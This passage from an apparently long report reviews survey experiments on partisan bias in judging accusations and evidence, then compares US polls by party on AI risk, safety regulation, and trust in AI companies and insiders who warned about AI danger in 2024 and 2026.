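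Only the Democratic figure changed, from 0.31 points to 0.03. The average of the two studies, weighted toward the more precise one, is about 0.1 for Democrats and 0.38 for Republicans. The best guess from this experiment is that Republicans were more biased, but the evidence is thin. In the larger study, the difference between the parties' effects was equivalent to about 20 points on a yes-or-no question. With 150 people in each cell, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. Significant differences found in studies this small are often larger than the true ones.

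In the larger study, participants who scored high on a scale of party attachment, with statements such as usually saying "we" about one's party, were no more biased than those who scored low. Similarly, Berliner found that strong partisans changed their views on presidential secrecy less than people who only leaned towards a party.

In both studies, Republicans gave the allegation lower ratings than Democrats did, whichever party Williams belonged to. In the larger study, the gap was 0.85 points when he was a Republican and 0.44 when he was a Democrat. This is the pattern labeled loyalty without reversal in the earlier arithmetic.

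Partisan gaps were larger in a poll about real politicians than in the larger experiment. Clarke and colleagues cite an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2020 on allegations of sexual misconduct against Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Among Democrats, 14% found the allegations against Biden credible and 70% found those against Trump credible. Among Republicans, the figures were 55% and 14%. The gaps were 56 points for Democrats and 41 for Republicans, compared with the equivalent of about 2 and 22 in the experiment. The researchers caution that the real allegations and the evidence for them were not equivalent, so the gaps in the poll may not reflect loyalty alone. In the experiment, however, nobody had ever voted for Doug Williams, and no party leader had defended him. The effect of loyalty in a live scandal probably falls between the two results.

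The accuser's apparent party may also have reduced the bias. The staffer worked for Williams and complained to his party, so readers would probably assume that she belonged to it too, and her presumed party changed whenever his did. People have good reason to take an accusation more seriously when it comes from the accused's own side, as Republicans said of Joseph Ziegler, the IRS agent who was a Democrat. An accuser from the opposing party, like the Ukraine complainant, might have produced a larger effect.

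### Judging the act instead of the accuser

In other experiments, the story presents the wrongdoing as fact, and participants judge how bad it was. They don't have to decide whether to believe a witness, so any bias must be in their moral judgment.

*Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal* (Claassen and Ensley, 2017) describes an experiment on dirty campaign tricks in a nationally representative survey of 1,000 Americans in 2010. Some participants read that a campaign had stolen its opponent's yard signs, and others that a campaign had made automated calls giving the opponent's supporters the wrong voting hours. The campaign was randomly identified as Republican or Democratic. A control group read no story.

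People thought the trick was more serious and less justified when the other party had done it. The researchers then compared partisans with independents, who have no side to defend. Partisans judged their own party's tricks about as independents did, but the other party's more harshly. This suggests that the bias came from harshness toward opponents rather than leniency toward their own side.

The smaller Clarke study shows the same pattern. Democrats rated the allegation at 5.37 when Williams was a Democrat, 5.35 when he had no party and 5.68 when he was a Republican. Republicans rated it at 4.84 when he was a Republican, 4.86 when he had no party and 5.21 when he was a Democrat. Clarke and colleagues also cite a Spanish experiment in which people judged corruption in their own party much as they judged it in a politician whose party they didn't know.

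If this holds for whistleblowers, the earlier arithmetic needs a correction, because loyalty would raise support for disclosures that help a person's party without lowering support for those that hurt it. Suppose 50% of independents believe a whistleblower, along with 50% of the accused party's supporters and 70% of the other party's. The 20-point gap between the parties would come from opponents believing the evidence too readily, but a journalist might write that loyalists were refusing to believe it. However, the comparison with neutral readers rests on small groups, so the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

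Claassen and Ensley were also surprised that participants reacted much the same to stealing signs and to misleading voters about polling hours, although the second does far more damage. If people don't distinguish between minor and serious offences, their judgments may depend more on whom they dislike than on what happened.

Paul Teas's *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 2,352 people in total, on how people respond when an official breaks a democratic norm and their own party benefits. Petrova (2026) describes both in detail in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first, 980 people each read three stories: an official sharply cut the time allowed for voting by mail, a governor ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, and a governor vetoed a popular bill from the other party. Teas randomly varied whether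 the act helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no clear effect on either party.

Supporters of both parties objected less when the act helped their side, but Republicans' objections fell more sharply than Democrats'. Republicans were also less opposed than Democrats to the restriction on mail voting, even when it gave their party no advantage. This looks like evidence that Republicans are less committed to democratic rules.

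Teas then ran the experiment again with 1,372 people and different acts. In one story, a governor cut election funding and polling places closed. In the other, a president labelled a domestic political group as terrorists, which barred its members from office. This time Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to excuse acts that helped their own party. If Republicans cared less about democratic rules in general, the gap should have appeared again. Teas concluded that the earlier gap came from mail voting, which party leaders had spent years attacking or defending. A subject can therefore be partisan regardless of which party is accused, which is one reason to ask how partisan AI has become.

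Participants in the first experiment also judged whether each act was democratic and whether it was fair. Republicans rated acts that helped their party as fairer but not as more democratic. They seem to have recognised that a rule had been broken and excused it anyway. Whistleblowers can do little to change that kind of judgment, because they supply evidence that something happened.

Partisans are sometimes no more lenient toward their own side. Myers, Wander and McGrath (2025), in *Electoral costs of political retaliation*, asked Americans about a governor whose bill the state's largest business had criticised. In one version, the governor removed the company's tax benefits, urged a boycott and proposed a law to block its expansion. In the others, the governor either criticised the company publicly or did nothing. The researchers randomly assigned the governor to the participant's own party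 or the other one. They surveyed 528 people in February 2024 and repeated the experiment with another 490 in April.

The researchers had expected people, especially Republicans, to tolerate retaliation by their own party's governor. Instead, on a scale from −10 to +10, retaliation reduced willingness to re-elect a governor of one's own party by 4.8 points among Democrats and 3.1 among Republicans. The penalty for the other party's governor was smaller, at 2.0 points among Democrats and 2.4 among Republicans, partly because few people had been willing to vote for that governor before the retaliation. The company was an outside critic, not a whistleblower, but whistleblowers often face retaliation too, and this is the best evidence here that voters dislike retaliation even when their own side does it.

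The table compares these experiments with the standard of 784 people in each cell. The figures are calculated as if the researchers divided people evenly between versions, with rating scales converted to yes-or-no points.

| Experiment | People per cell, roughly | Smallest difference between two effects it could reliably detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan and colleagues, all participants | 148 | 23 points | Standards for reporting varied with ideology, outlet and target |
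| Clarke and colleagues, smaller study | 58 | 37 points | No reliable bias |
| Clarke and colleagues, larger study | 150 | 23 points | Bias among Republicans only |
| Claassen and Ensley | 250 at most | 18 points at best | Both parties harsher on opponents |
| Teas, mail voting and other acts | 163 for each story | 22 points | Both biased, Republicans more |
| Teas, polling places and terrorist label | 229 with both stories combined | 19 points | Both biased about equally |
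| Myers and colleagues, both rounds | 152 | 23 points | Own governor punished at least as much |

None of them reaches half the standard. They are good enough to show that many people judge the other party more harshly, but not to settle which party's supporters do so more. The two results that point to Republicans come from studies in which a moderate difference could easily have appeared or disappeared by chance.

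### Evidence that moves people despite their party

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran a much larger experiment to test whether party loyalty stops people from listening to opposing arguments. Their article, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, covers 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden took part in September 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). On each issue, participants saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

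Some Trump voters, for example, read that a 2014 Senate report had cast doubt on whether waterboarding suspected terrorists produces reliable intelligence. Some also learned that Trump supported the technique. If loyalty makes people less open to opposing evidence, the message should have had less effect on those who knew Trump's view.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the message alone moves opinion 5 points one way and the leader's position alone moves it 8 points the other way. People who weigh the two separately should end up about 3 points towards the leader when they see both. People who ignore evidence against their leader should end up 8 points towards the leader, as if they had never read the message. The researchers found the first pattern. The leaders' positions had a large influence, often larger than that of the messages, but the messages worked about as well whether or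 not people also saw the leader's position.

This study had at least 1,250 people in each condition, answering on several issues, which is well above the standard of 784. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several further checks. A null result from a study this large is more informative than one from the smaller Clarke study.

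However, the study tested responses to policy messages, not accusations. To be persuaded by a message about waterboarding, Trump voters only had to disagree with Trump about a policy, which is easier than believing that he did something wrong. Participants also saw their leader's position without supporting arguments, whereas in 2019 Trump's supporters heard his position on the Ukraine complaint along with many reasons to distrust the complainant.

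Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a real accusation, the Partygate scandal over gatherings held in British government offices during COVID-19 restrictions. A video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare people interviewed before and after its release.

After the video, independents and even supporters of the governing party thought worse of the government's handling of the pandemic, liked the party less, and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Supporters of the opposing party barely changed their views, probably because they already expected the worst and had rated the government so low that there was little room to go lower. This fits the earlier Bayes example, in which evidence has little effect on people who are already almost certain of guilt.

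Onishi argues that motivated reasoning weakens when there is clear evidence of severe misconduct and when one party is clearly responsible. This is plausible, but both conditions were present in this case, so the study cannot show what would have happened without them. The accused party was also not randomly assigned, so the study cannot show whether the opposition's supporters would have been equally willing to punish their own leaders.

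### What hostility does

*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) comes closest to explaining why some researchers find that partisans are open to evidence and others find that they are not. Kim's experiments were about the Affordable Care Act, the health law that Democrats passed under Barack Obama. In 2016, 1,514 people read either an unrelated text or an article that used strong or weak evidence to argue that the law was speeding up or slowing down the growth of health costs.

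Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the position the article argued for, even when it contradicted their party. On average, the articles narrowed the partisan gap in attitudes to the law by about 4 points. Strong evidence moved people further than weak evidence, but partisans were no more biased when the evidence was weak. When Kim questioned participants again about 80 and 160 days later, most of the effect had gone, and people had forgotten welcome information as easily as unwelcome information.

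In 2018 Kim studied 4,506 new participants and tried to make some of them angrier. Before reading the article, some wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The second task widened the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 6 to 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Separately, some participants read a version of the article with insults added, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim classed the context as hostile for anyone who did the second writing task, read the insults, or both.

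| How far the article moved people towards its argument | Calm context | Hostile context |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial information | 4 points | 7 points |
| Uncongenial information | 6 points | 3 points |

In the calm context, partisans changed their minds about as much as a simulated unbiased reasoner would have. In the hostile context they did not, and Democrats and Republicans were further apart after reading the same article than before. Unwelcome information still had some effect on average, but only half as much as in the calm context. A polite article defending the law produced a 6-point shift among Republicans who had criticised their own party, but none among those who had written about what they disliked in the Democratic Party.

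This is unusually good evidence of motivated reasoning. Because the writing tasks were assigned at random, the two groups started with similar knowledge and values, so different priors can't explain their different reactions. The effect of the insults is more ambiguous, since a reader can reasonably distrust an author who calls people idiots. But the writing task changed people's reactions to an identical article.

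The calm group had just criticised its own party, which might have made it unusually open to persuasion, but the 2016 participants behaved in much the same way without doing a writing task. The more serious limitations are that both experiments used Mechanical Turk volunteers and the same health law, and that Kim didn't follow up the 2018 participants, so nobody knows how long the effect of hostility lasts.

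### Reconciling the results

The clarity of the evidence partly explains why these studies disagree. Clarke's participants had one person's word against another's, and Republicans judged it partly by party. When the misconduct was on video, as in Britain, or presented as fact, as in the story about the governor, people turned against their own side. Yet the dirty tricks were also presented as fact, and partisans still judged their opponents more harshly.

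Clear evidence seems to settle what happened, but not how much it matters or whether the accusers played fair. *Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even after juries convicted both men, voters put more mental effort into defending their own party's politician and finding fault with the other's. Party loyalty also influenced whether they saw the proceedings as legitimate. The Ukraine call record likewise left people room to argue about importance and fairness.

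Hostility probably explains more. Most survey experiments are polite, and their politicians are invented or their topics are dry. When a real president is accused, both sides trade insults within days, and the whistleblower becomes part of the fight. Kim's results suggest that an unwelcome disclosure would be perhaps half as persuasive in those conditions. That estimate is rough at best, since it comes from articles about health costs, but it would mean that the way politicians talk about a whistleblower affects how persuasive the evidence is.

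The studies also measure different things, which explains some of the apparent conflict between them. Tappin, Kim and Onishi measured how much evidence changes people's views, while the 2019 polls measured what views people held. Both parties can shift by the same amount and remain just as far apart. In the experiment on retaliation, sharing the governor's party raised participants' willingness to vote for the governor by almost 7 points, more than retaliation lowered it. A poll taken after the governor had retaliated would have found a wide partisan gap, and readers might have concluded that the facts had made no difference to anyone.

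Most of these experiments measured views of the accused, an act or a policy. Only Clarke and colleagues asked whether the accuser was telling the truth, and Duncan and colleagues asked what journalists should publish. None of the researchers asked whether the accuser deserved protection, the question on which Democrats and Republicans were furthest apart in 2019.

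## How far opinion on AI already divides by party

AI companies belong to no party, so a warning about one does not directly hurt Democrats or Republicans. One side can still welcome the warning if people associate the company, or AI in general, with the other side. *Partisan coding* happens when people come to see a subject as belonging to one party. Teas thought this had happened to mail voting. If it has happened to AI, an *AI insider* (a current or former employee of a company that builds advanced AI) would face a divided audience before anyone had looked at the evidence.

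Polls seem to disagree about whether opinion on AI divides by party, partly because that opinion covers four different questions: how dangerous AI is, whether the government should impose safety rules, whether people like the technology, and whether they trust the companies that build it. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want strict rules for its maker.

### Perceived danger

In 2025 Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. That April, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled a nationally representative sample and found that small majorities of both parties expected AI to threaten humanity's future (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In October, University of Wisconsin researchers surveyed 2,519 adults online, with university and foundation funding, and found almost no difference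 between the parties (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

Warnings from inside the industry then dominated the news in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to slow down together. Trump opposed a slowdown.

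Several pollsters measured opinion over the next few weeks. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, which compared people by their 2024 vote rather than their party. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers The Economist's poll of 18–21 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) covers a poll that ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos published on 21 October.

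| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin, October 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| AI's risks are very serious | The Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
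| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |

Each row of the table is a different question, so although the parties look further apart in 2026, the table can't be used to measure how far either party's opinion moved. The two most similar questions, from UMass Amherst and Politico, were asked seventeen months apart and produced gaps of 7 and 10 points, which is hardly any change. The wider gaps come from questions about how dangerous AI is or how fast it is being developed. Opinions about pace are partly opinions about policy, so a Republican who thought AI dangerous might still call the pace about right for fear of falling behind China, which was Trump's argument against slowing down.

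Wording probably does not explain all of the difference between the polls. The Wisconsin survey also found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. A year later, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". The answer scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but only the Republican figures are far apart. Republicans may have taken a cue from Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax", or they may have judged the warnings on their merits and found them overblown.

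In Politico's poll, 17% of adults were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think so.

The gap between the parties also depends on the kind of harm. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. The widest gap was over economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. The parties argued about inequality before chatbots existed, so an insider who warned about AI's effect on it would be joining that dispute.

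### Support for safety rules

In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% of adults said yes and 9% preferred faster development. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so it had no obvious interest in a result favouring slower development.

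Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026 to make a similar choice, between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together.

Groups with a stake in regulation sponsored some of the other polls. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10–11 June 2026 and published the answers in *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute describes its work as independent, but the title of the accompanying report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows which result it wanted to stress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI regulation, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing of AI models and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). When the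 AI Policy Institute offered a choice between required and voluntary review a month later, 62% of Republicans chose required review and 24% chose voluntary. The advocacy group's figure is therefore somewhat high but not far off.

Three polls followed the September warnings. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September but doesn't name a sponsor. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports a CNN poll released later that month. Reuters and Ipsos finished a six-day poll of registered voters on 5 October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises that poll, and a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), breaks the results down by party.

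| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI strictly | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 | 1.7 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 | 1.9 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 | 1.5 |
| Require safety measures rather than have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 | 1.4 |
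| Require safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 | 1.5 |
| The government has not done enough to regulate AI | CNN, September 2026 | 85% | 63% | 22 | 3.3 |
| Regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 | 2.6 |

The last column divides the Democrats' odds of agreeing by the Republicans', because percentage gaps shrink when nearly everyone agrees. In the Gallup poll those odds are 88 to 12 and 79 to 21, or about 7.3 and 3.8, which gives a ratio of 1.9. ABC's 16-point gap on human extinction gives 2.1. By this measure, the parties differed nearly as much on Gallup's question, which people usually cite as evidence of consensus, as on whether AI might well kill everyone. Still, large majorities of both parties want the rules, and that is the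 consensus that matters to a legislator.

Eichen and colleagues also described the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, despite a 12-point gap in their own poll. They based this on the finding that party no longer predicted people's answers once they had controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for ideology also removes much of the difference between the parties.

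The news of September 2026 barely changed the partisan gap on whether to put protecting the public before promoting innovation. Fox News found a 6-point gap in May, and *Trump and AI* recorded a 7-point gap on a very similar choice in September. The two wide gaps come from questions that imply a judgement on the government in office. People who said the government had not done enough were criticising a Republican administration, and those who asked for stricter rules were doing so more mildly. In Monmouth's 2019 poll, Republicans were likewise readier to support the reporting rule than to condemn Maguire's breach of it. On AI, though, most Republicans also criticised the government, and a third of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos that the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

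People who agree on the purpose of a rule can also disagree about its form. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible" and gave 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap in its study, but its full results contain wider gaps. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. Given a choice between keeping data centres out of their community and allowing them with safeguards, 44% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans preferred to keep them out.

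The institute's highest figures also need some discounting. In its survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. That statement presents the danger as fact and includes no counterargument. The questions that paired each policy with an objection are better evidence, and the parties were mostly close on those too. With only about 350 people from each party in the sample, a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

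### Liking for AI

Republicans now view AI more favorably than Democrats do, but this gap seems to be recent. In October 2025, 27% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans in the Wisconsin survey expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society. The survey report's summary gives Republicans a lead of about ten points on a looser measure of benefit, but its detailed table shows no lead. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research, by 54% to 45%.

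By June 2026 a modest gap had appeared between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 23% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI. The news site Axios reported that in its 2026 Harris Poll survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had come to see AI more positively over the past year. In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said in an ABC poll that AI was bad for society, while 51% of Republicans called it good.

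The questions differ, so the apparent growth in the party gap from 2 points to 9 and then 16 is only suggestive. Age may explain some of it. Young Americans lean Democratic, and Axios suggested that their worries about entry-level jobs had contributed to the shift. ABC's figures fit that: 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But when the AI Policy Institute asked a different question, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. Until a pollster publishes party figures within each age group, nobody can tell how much of the gap in liking AI comes from party.

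### Trust in companies and in the government

The parties have moved furthest apart in their trust of particular companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and for Meta, TikTok and X. This is the best evidence of change in any of these polls, because Harris measured the same thing in both years.

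The Washington Times (2026) overstated the result when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favourable view of such companies, which a 12-point gap in scores does not show. Axios noted that the White House had changed hands between the two surveys and suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured Republicans. If so, they were responding to a party cue, but OpenAI and its products also changed a great deal in those two years, which may also have affected opinion.

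Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, and the company ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, so there is no trend to report. The small gap is surprising because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies earlier in the year to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Republicans might have been expected to turn against the company and Democrats to support it. Perhaps few people followed the dispute, or perhaps Democrats' growing dislike of AI offset their sympathy for a company that defied Trump. In the second case, partisanship would have affected opinion of Anthropic despite the small gap.

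The parties are even more divided over whether to trust whoever oversees the companies. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, The Washington Times reported. This trust probably depends on who is president, as opinion on surveillance did under Bush and Obama, and the gap might well reverse under a Democrat.

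In the September 2026 *Trump and AI* poll, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure. Since 77% of Republicans approved of his overall job performance, nearly half of that group did not approve of his handling of AI policy.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Roughly three in ten supporters of each party said neither was.

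### Whether people believe the insiders

These polls only indirectly measure what matters most here, whether people believe employees who warn about their companies. Politico asked about AI leaders instead, and 26% of adults thought the leaders' talk of existential danger was a marketing stunt. Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying" the warnings, which goes a bit far, since a person can reject the marketing theory and still think the leaders are mistaken. He gives no party figures for the Politico question.

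People can believe these warnings without trusting the people who make them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An executive who warns that their own product may kill people seems to speak against their own interest, which can make the warning believable. An employee who resigns to give the same warning has even less to gain from advertising the product. The public may therefore believe insiders at least as readily as their bosses, but that is a guess until pollsters ask.

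Democrats and Republicans support protecting AI whistleblowers at similar rates. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans and 69% of independents supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The institute told respondents that the bill would also override agreements that keep employees silent, and gave them the opposing argument that employees might leak company secrets in the name of safety.

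Marist's 2020 question about protecting federal employees had produced a 16-point gap, with more support among Democrats. The two results may differ because an accused private company is less closely tied to a president than a federal agency is. The wording may also have contributed. The institute called the bill bipartisan and named its sponsors, Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, so respondents from both parties knew that a senator from their own side backed it.

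### What happens when a question names a side

The institute's other questions suggest how much such cues might matter. When a question described tests of AI models that the federal government, then under Trump, was already arranging with companies, Republicans supported the tests more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%. The parties were almost level, at 66% and 64%, when a question described a formal safety review that White House officials were considering. Democrats were ahead, by 67% to 61%, when a question proposed government-led safety standards without mentioning anything the administration was doing.

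So which party favored government oversight more depended on whether the question linked it to Trump's government. Some Republicans may have followed that cue, and some Democrats may have sincerely doubted that this administration should inspect AI models. The questions also differed in subject. The first was about national security, and more Republicans than Democrats (72% to 61%) also favored keeping AI technology from China and Russia.

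Isolating the effect of a leader's cue would take an experiment with more people than an ordinary poll includes. If a pollster split 340 Republicans at random into two groups of 170 and showed only one group the leader's name, the poll could reliably detect only an effect of about 15 points or more. The much larger study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that leaders' positions had a strong influence on people's views of other policy issues. Most people's views on AI are newer than their views on issues such as taxes, so there is little reason to expect leaders to have less influence on them.

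### Which disclosures would be congenial to one side

AI's dangers and safety rules are the least likely subjects to provoke a partisan reaction, because majorities of both parties share the main worries and want the companies restrained. Trump's record on AI is the most likely to, followed by the reputation of particular companies. The partisan reaction to an *AI safety disclosure*, an insider's public or official report of danger or neglected safeguards at an AI company, would therefore depend on whom it accused and of what. The last column below is inferred from the polls, none of which asked about an actual disclosure.

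| What an insider reports | Nearest poll result | Likely reception |
|---|---|---|
| A company's systems are hackable or hard to control | Majorities of both parties see a high risk of AI hacking, and over 80% of both want an off switch | Much the same in both parties |
| OpenAI neglected safeguards | OpenAI's reputation is 12 points higher among Republicans | Somewhat congenial to Democrats |
| Anthropic neglected safeguards | Reputation gap of 1 point | No clear side |
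| Data centres are doing harm | 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would limit their construction | Congenial to Democrats |
| AI technology is reaching China | 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans support export controls | Slightly more welcome to Republicans |
| The Trump administration ignored a known danger | 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of Trump's AI policy | Strongly congenial to Democrats |

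Only the last disclosure is congenial in the strict sense, because it accuses a party's leader. The others would hurt a party only by association, and on present evidence most of those associations are loose. The first kind of report could also become the last kind if officials had received the warning earlier and done nothing.

Republicans and Democrats support the whistleblower bill almost equally, but their reactions to individual AI insiders could still divide by party. In the earlier arithmetic, the party that is more supportive changes with the target of the disclosure only if the effect of loyalty, 2*c*, exceeds the standing difference between the parties, *b*. That difference might be as large as 16 points for federal whistleblowers, but for AI insiders, judging by support for the bill, it is about 2 points in the Republicans' favour. If loyalty added only 5 points to a party's support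 for disclosures it welcomed and took 5 from its support for those it didn't, Democrats would be more supportive by 8 points when the accused was close to Republicans, and Republicans by 12 when the accused was close to Democrats.

Republican opinion on AI is probably less settled than Democratic opinion. Most Republicans want safety rules, but they view AI companies more favourably than Democrats do, and two in five had no opinion of Trump's AI policy in September 2026. Republican leaders therefore have more room to sway their voters for or against AI whistleblowers.

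## How politicians have received warnings from AI company insiders

AI company insiders have gone public in two waves, in 2024 and in the autumn of 2026. In 2024, senators of both parties took up their complaints. In 2026, most of the politicians who did so were Democrats, and Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, though many Republicans did not follow him.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain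 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has promoted whistleblower laws for decades, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements that summer. Five members of the Senate's Democratic caucus, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, did the same. In September 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing at which William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified. Because the open letter was about the companies, neither party had to defend a president against it.

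The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that Congress ignored the insiders who spoke up before 2026. The letters and the hearing show that this is an overstatement, but the newspaper is right about the outcome, since none of the more than 150 AI bills that came before one recent Congress became law.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he left. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he also objected to unsafe development practices and thought people underestimated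 what AI could do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger still worked there, which makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled leaver who had misread his colleagues. But the two men could only confirm what people inside the company believed. The White House record had largely settled what Trump said to Zelensky, but no document could settle whether this belief was true, so a politician of either party could honestly accept that Coxon was sincere and still reject his forecast.

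Three days later Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a human shut down an AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee.

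A few Republicans also responded. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Lieu's partner on the kill-switch bill, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Republican leaders in Congress showed no urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres before a six-week recess that would last until after the November elections.

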